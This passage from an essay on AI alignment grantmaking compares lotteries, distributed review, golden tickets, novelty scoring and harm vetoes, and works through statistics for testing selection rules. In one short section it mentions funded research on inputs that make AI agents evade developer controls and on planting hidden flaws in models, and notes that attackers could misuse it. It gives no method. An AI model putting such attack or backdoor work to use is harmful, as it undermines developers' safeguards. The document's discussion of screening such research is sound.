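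The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the most conventional process. Its Alignment Project, which had £27 million available, received more than 800 applications in 2025, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore funded about 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. According to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), staff called research sponsors judged short expressions of interest and helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Applications had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity.

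A rule like that can work against innovative projects even though innovation is one of its criteria. If the five judgments were independent and a typical applicant had a 66% chance of passing each, about 12.5% would pass them all, close to the share that reached the shortlist. An unusual project that was half as likely to pass on feasibility would then be half as likely to pass overall, even if it scored as well as any other on innovation. The institute also planned to tell applicants the first-stage results eight days after the deadline. Reviewers could start on early submissions, but that schedule leaves little time to understand an unusual idea.

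Other programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute made 20 systemic safety grants from over 300 applications, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications, according to its *Grantmaking* page.

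### Is money the thing that runs short?

A draw affects which proposals get funded only when more proposals deserve funding than the budget can cover. In some years in New Zealand, every proposal that reached the draw was funded.

Money doesn't seem to limit Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that its staff have had no good applications to fill some important gaps. They expected to give away about $1 billion from their main donor in 2026, or about $14 million for each of 70 staff, up from less than $6 million each in 2025. The organisation has since moved staff from judging applications to finding founders and helping them start new groups. It closed a technical safety call to free people for this work, and closed its AI governance call in January 2026 for the same reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.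 When staff recruit grantees themselves, there is no pool of applications for a lottery to draw from.

Elsewhere, limited budgets do seem to leave good work unfunded. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly accepted or rejected, and explains that more donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. Tie-breaking lotteries are designed for such borderline applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated its 2025 round with $5 million more and with $15 million more. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that most of the extra money would have gone to organisations that had already won grants. This is stronger evidence of unmet need than of good ideas that nobody was funding.

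The Alignment Project funded 7.5% of applications and rejected more than 700, but these figures don't show that many of the rejected proposals were worth funding. It would be more useful to know how many of the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected were worth funding, but the institute hasn't published that number.

If grantmakers are in short supply, a lottery helps only partly. It saves the time that staff would have spent ranking the pool, but they still have to screen every proposal. Distributed review adds evaluators as applications arrive. If 800 applicants each read eight expressions of interest and spent ten minutes on each, they would supply about 1,070 hours of reading, or 80 minutes per applicant. Coefficient Giving could try distributed review on a reopened call before concluding that it has to choose between open calls and headhunting. The reading would take up alignment researchers'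 time, though, which is also scarce.

### Do reviewers of alignment proposals disagree?

If all reviewers agree about a proposal, adding reviewers or a golden ticket will change little. No alignment funder seems to have published individual reviewers' scores. The closest thing is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of what each track recommended for each organisation. The table also lists a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which allocates money according to the average of everyone's estimates.

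| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Averaged recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

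The first three got almost everything from one track and nothing from the averaged recommender, while the last two got more from the average than from any track. In the whole table, about a third of the recipients had support from only one track, and about two thirds got nothing from the averaged recommender. This fits the purpose of the S-Process. According to a summary of Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, it favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

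These gaps may mean less than they appear to. Recommenders discussed the applications and adjusted their estimates, so some of the differences may reflect a division of labour. An extra dollar is worth less to an organisation that another track has already funded, so a recommender could give zero to an organisation they thought was good. The averaged recommender also controlled only about a tenth of the money. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so a conflict of interest could explain why that track gave MIRI so little.

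Even real disagreement wouldn't show that averaging hurts novel research. MIRI is one of the oldest organisations in the field, and people disagree about it for reasons that have little to do with how new its ideas are. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. Alignment could be different, because two reviewers with different views of how AI might go wrong can agree that a project is well designed and still disagree about whether it matters. A funder could test whether alignment reviewers disagree more about novel proposals by giving the same expressions of interest to two sets of reviewers who don't confer.

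### Measuring novelty and success

Boudreau and colleagues could measure novelty because medicine has an official vocabulary and a database that covers most of its literature. Alignment research has neither. Many of its ideas first appear in preprints and forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly, so novelty measures based on cited journals would miss many of them.

A funder could estimate a proposal's novelty by comparing its text with the funder's past grants. This takes little work, but it rewards new words as much as new ideas, and the vocabulary of a young field changes often. The funder could also check, as a rough test, whether the proposal falls outside all 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's call. However, Open Philanthropy warns in the call that its list is biased towards areas its evaluators know, so a proposal outside the list could be new, or it could be familiar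 work from a field those evaluators don't follow.

For now, people are probably better at measuring novelty. Two or more trained coders could compare each proposal with a written list of existing lines of research, without seeing names or merit scores. They might give 0 for a repeat, 1 for a variation, 2 for an unusual combination and 3 for something that fits nowhere on the list. Coders will disagree, as reviewers do, but averaging their scores makes the result more reliable. If one coder's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the average of two coders' scores has a reliability of 0.57, and the average of four has 0.73.

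Success is even harder to measure. A project can produce a well-cited paper without making any AI system safer, and one that shows a popular approach can't work may be valuable but look like a failure. Citations also accumulate slowly, and most slowly for novel papers. That is a problem for funders such as Coefficient Giving, which has a team planning for transformative AI within a few years, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A trial that measures which proposals win can produce results within weeks, so a funder that needs answers soon should make that its main outcome and treat citations as a secondary one.

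### A field where applicants know one another

Distributed review works worst when reviewers recognise the proposals of friends and rivals, and hiding names doesn't help much in a small field. The number of applicants matters more than their goodwill. In a call with 800 applicants who each review eight proposals at random, the chance of receiving a given friend's proposal is about 1%. In a group of 25 who each review seven, it is 29%.

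Matching reviewers to proposals by expertise brings the problem back. If 40 of the 800 work on the same topic and software gives each of them only proposals from that group, the chance rises to about 21%. A funder would have to choose between reviewers who understand the proposal and reviewers who don't know its author. It could split the applicants into two pools and have each pool review the other's proposals, as Britain's biology council did. This works with hundreds of applications, which the Alignment Project had. A round like the AI Safety Fund's, with 11 winners, may have too few.

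Panels have the same weakness. For example, two MIRI leaders were on a track that was judging MIRI. The Alignment Project keeps research sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This makes sense if sponsors favor every applicant whose proposal they helped improve. But a sponsor who has worked through an unusual proposal with the applicant may understand it best, and the rule keeps that person out of the decision.

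Nomination depends on personal connections more than any other method does. FAR.AI's programme can't fund a stranger, however good the idea. A funder with that little capacity for review could hold a lottery first, as CoARA describes, and then evaluate as many of the drawn applicants as it has time for. It would still fully assess applicants before funding them, so the lottery would do little to lower the quality of the research it funds, though reviewers would spend some time on weak applications.

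### Check for harm before any draw

In most sciences the worst likely result of a bad grant is wasted money, but some alignment projects could do damage. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find inputs that make AI agents do what their developers tried to prevent, and for studies that plant hidden flaws in models to see whether safety training removes them. Attackers could use some of this work, though defenders need it. Other projects might make AI systems more capable along the way.

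A lottery doesn't screen out harmful projects. Golden tickets are riskier, because the most enthusiastic reviewer makes the decision. Suppose each of 12 recommenders independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one. If any one of them can fund it alone, it has a 46% chance of being funded. Funders therefore have to check for harm before the draw or the use of a ticket, and neither should override that check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2019 process included a veto, according to a summary of its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*.

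But a veto also gives reviewers another chance to mark down novelty, since it is easier to imagine an unfamiliar project going wrong. The number of people who can block a proposal matters a lot. Suppose three checkers each catch 80% of harmful projects and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one checker can block | 99% | 27% |
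| Two of three must agree | 90% | 3% |

Which rule is better depends on how common and how bad the harmful projects are. With one harmful proposal in 100, the strict rule blocks about 24 more harmless proposals and stops an extra harmful one only about once in ten rounds. That may be worth it for research that could cause a disaster but probably isn't for ordinary risks, so a funder could use the strict rule only for projects that involve dangerous capabilities.

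The checkers should decide only whether the project could cause serious harm and, if so, write down how. A checker who can't describe the harm probably just dislikes the proposal. If the novelty coders also score the blocked proposals, the funder can see whether the checkers mostly block unusual work.

### Match the remedy to the fault

Each remedy does something only for a particular fault, and needs conditions that not every alignment funder meets.

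| Fault | Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A panel marks novel proposals down when it ranks the fundable ones | Partial lottery | More fundable proposals than grants, and a screen that lets novel ones through |
| A funder has too few evaluators, or they know only some areas | Distributed review | A large call, and reviewers who aren't competing with the people they judge |
| Averaging buries a lone enthusiast | Golden tickets, or recommenders with their own budgets | Novel proposals with at least one strong supporter, and a harm check first |
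| Only well-connected people get evaluated | A draw to decide whom to evaluate | A full review after the draw |
| Reviewers consistently take points off for novelty | Credit for novelty, or a reserved budget | Novelty scores that are fairly reliable |
| Applicants don't propose untried ideas | A different brief or longer grants | Applicants who believe the funder means it |

The last row may matter most at the largest funder. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call marked its favourite topics with a star and others with a dagger to indicate a high bar. The dagger topics included conceptual work on what the risks are and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, which the call described as entirely new research agendas in case none of the existing approaches is enough. The call encouraged applicants who were considering more than one topic to avoid those with daggers.

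The high bar may be justified. Staff may have seen many grand plans and few workable ones, and a weak moonshot takes a lot of work to investigate. But if exploratory proposals were rare in that call, the funder had told people not to send them, and no selection rule can fix that. The funder could remove the daggers for one round, read the extra 300-word submissions, and see whether any were good. This would be less work than testing a lottery.

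The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has something close to golden tickets, so it probably has little to gain from adding them. It could learn more by checking whether the projects backed by only one track were more novel than those chosen by averaging. The Alignment Project is the best candidate for a lottery or distributed review, because it had more than 13 applicants for each grant and uses a panel to choose from a shortlist.

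### A design a funder could run

A funder that wanted to know whether a new rule brings in more novel research could build the test into an ordinary round.

1. **Publish the rule before the call opens.** Applicants should know how many grants each method will award, who can veto a project and why, and how the funder will measure novelty. They can then respond to the rule in what they propose. It also stops the funder from choosing a flattering measure after it has seen the results.
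2. **Check eligibility and harm**, with written reasons for every veto.
3. **Score merit and novelty separately.** Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the plan could answer it. Coders judge how far the idea lies from existing work. Neither group sees the other's scores.
4. **Run two rules on the same pool.** A panel ranks the fundable proposals and seals its list. The funder then draws lots among all of them, including the panel's favourites. It could use distributed review in place of the draw, as the Volkswagen Foundation did when it put the same proposals through two routes.
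5. **Fund from both lists.** Keep a record of which rule chose each project, and don't tell the grantees or the people who later judge their work.

Funding both lists costs less than it sounds, because they overlap. Suppose there are 100 proposals in the pool and money for 60. If each rule picks 37, about 14 will be on both lists, making 60 grants in all. The 14 shared projects count for both rules. The drawn projects will be slightly weaker on average, as in the imaginary call.

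Merit scores may already include a penalty for novelty, because a reviewer who doesn't understand an idea can call the plan weak. Asking reviewers narrow questions helps a little, but a better check is to compare proposals with the same merit score and see whether the panel ranked the more novel ones lower. If it did, the panel is penalizing novelty beyond any penalty in the reviewers' scores.

### Why one round is too small

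Suppose 10% of the grants under panel review are novel and a new rule would raise that to 20%. For two separate groups of grants, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With shares of 0.1 and 0.2, $n$ is about 199 per group, or 398 grants in all.

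| Grants | Number | Share of the 398 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety grants in 2025 | 226 | 57% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | 89 | 22% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 15% |
| UK systemic safety grants | 20 | 5% |
| AI Safety Fund cohort | 11 | 3% |

These grants total 406, barely enough, and many paid for policy work, training or running costs instead of alignment research. If the Alignment Project split its 60 grants between two rules, it would have about a 19% chance of detecting a doubling of the novel share from 10% to 20%. For an 80% chance, the new rule would have to raise the share to about 41%.

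Coding errors make this worse. Suppose the coders recognise 80% of novel projects and wrongly label 10% of ordinary ones as novel. True shares of 10% and 20% would then be measured as 17% and 24%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and the trial needs about 521 grants per group, more than two and a half times as many. Spending on more and better coders may therefore improve the trial more than funding extra grants.

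Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, worked through a similar problem for a British programme that tests health treatments. They imagined a trial comparing funding by lottery with funding by the usual committee, with benefit to patients as the outcome. To detect a gain of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power, it would need 264 funded studies, or 1,320 applications at a 20% success rate. They assumed 180 suitable applications a year, so allocation alone would take 7.3 years. Carrying out the studies and getting treatments into use would take about ten more. They guessed that running the trial might cost £1 million, on top of grants the funder would have made anyway.

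A 17-year wait for results is too long to help anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. But Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that funders should give up on trials. Their main point is that a trial's sample size depends on which outcome the funder chooses to measure. A call with 100 applications, four reviews each and a 10% success rate produces 400 reviews but only ten awards. A funder can use all 100 applications to study which proposals get marked down, but only the ten awards to study what the grants achieved.

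### Pooling across funders

Several funders can combine their rounds to reach a useful sample size, but they can't just add up the grants. For example, suppose the selection rule makes no difference to novelty at either of two funders. At the first, 30% of grants are novel under either rule, and it awards 80 by draw and 20 by panel. At the second, 10% are novel, and it awards 20 by draw and 80 by panel. Added together, 26% of the drawn grants are novel and 14% of the panel's. The whole gap arises because the first funder, whose grants are more often novel, used the draw more.

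Each funder should instead run both rules in its own round and calculate its own gap, $d_i$. The pooled estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise results:

$$D = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{variance of } d_i}$$

If four funders each made 50 grants under each rule, and the true shares were 10% and 20%, each funder's estimated gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, too large to detect the ten-point difference reliably. Pooling the four funders' results would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points, and the difference would then be detected about 80% of the time.

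This works only if the funders agree on what counts as novel and screen proposals in similar ways. Ideally, one team would code novelty for all of them. If a draw helps novel proposals at one funder and hurts them at another, the average effect won't describe either funder, and finding out why they differ would require data from more funders.

Agreement of this kind is rare. In a published review of the paper by Stafford and colleagues, Merle Jacob of Lund University pointed out that few grants have several funders, and that different legal powers complicate the ones that do. She suggested that one funder might use the method in several of its own schemes. Alignment funders are better placed, because the Alignment Project already brings governments, companies and charities into one coalition with one set of criteria. But the UK AI Security Institute says on its *The Alignment Project* page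 that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. In the meantime, the funders could share coders without sharing money or decisions.

### What a paired comparison can still show

A funder with a single round can learn a good deal by comparing two rules on the same proposals. If one of the rules is a lottery, the funder doesn't have to hold the draw. Stafford and colleagues point out that anyone can calculate exactly what a draw would have done with a given pool, whereas a panel's choices are unknown until it makes them. In what they call a shadow experiment, the funder makes its decisions as usual and compares them with the draws it could have held.

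If a round the size of the Alignment Project's had 101 fundable proposals, 20 of them novel, a lottery for its 60 grants would fund about 12 novel proposals on average, with less than a 2% chance of funding seven or fewer. If the panel funds seven or fewer, the funder can be fairly sure that the panel prefers conventional work. This test would detect a panel that typically funded six novel proposals, or 10% of the grants, in about four rounds out of five.

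This is the same difference, 10% against 20%, that needed 398 grants to detect, but here 60 are enough. The funder can calculate the draw's average exactly, so it has no sampling error. Both rules also choose from the same proposals, so differences in who applied can't affect the comparison. And because the round funds more than half the pool, a panel that picks only six of the 20 novel proposals (30%) must fund 54 of the other 81 (67%), a large gap that is easy to detect. With only 20 grants for the same 101 proposals, the draw would fund four novel ones on average, and the funder could be equally sure of a difference only if the panel picked none.

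The test covers only the final choice. The Alignment Project cut about 87% of its applications before that, so most novel ideas would have dropped out at the screening stage. With 800 applications, the funder could test that stage too. If 160 of them were novel, and 6% of those reached the shortlist compared with 14% of the others, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two coders could each label all 800 in about 270 hours combined, at ten minutes per application. The institute already holds the applications, so it would not need to run another call.

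A lower pass rate could also mean that the novel applications were weaker. To check, the funder could take a random sample of rejected and shortlisted applications, hide the decisions, and ask new reviewers to score merit alone.

Distributed review can't be simulated, because somebody has to read the proposals. But when applicants and a panel score the same set, the funder learns something from every proposal, including those that neither group would fund. Suppose the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.4 and a fifth of the proposals are novel. With 100 proposals, the funder could reliably detect that one group penalises novelty more than the other if the difference were at least about 0.77 standard deviations. With 800, it could detect a difference of 0.27. A difference of that size could easily change which novel proposals get funded, but the funder wouldn't see it by comparing only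 the winners.

The funder does need a real draw to find out whether the novel projects were worth funding, because a shadow experiment gives no money to the proposals the panel ranked low. A few years later, it can ask assessors who haven't seen the panel's sealed ranking to judge the projects' results, and compare their verdicts with the ranking. One round of 37 drawn grants would be enough to detect a correlation between rank and results only if it were about 0.45 or higher. The NIH figures suggest the true correlation is smaller, so the funder would have to repeat the draw over several rounds.
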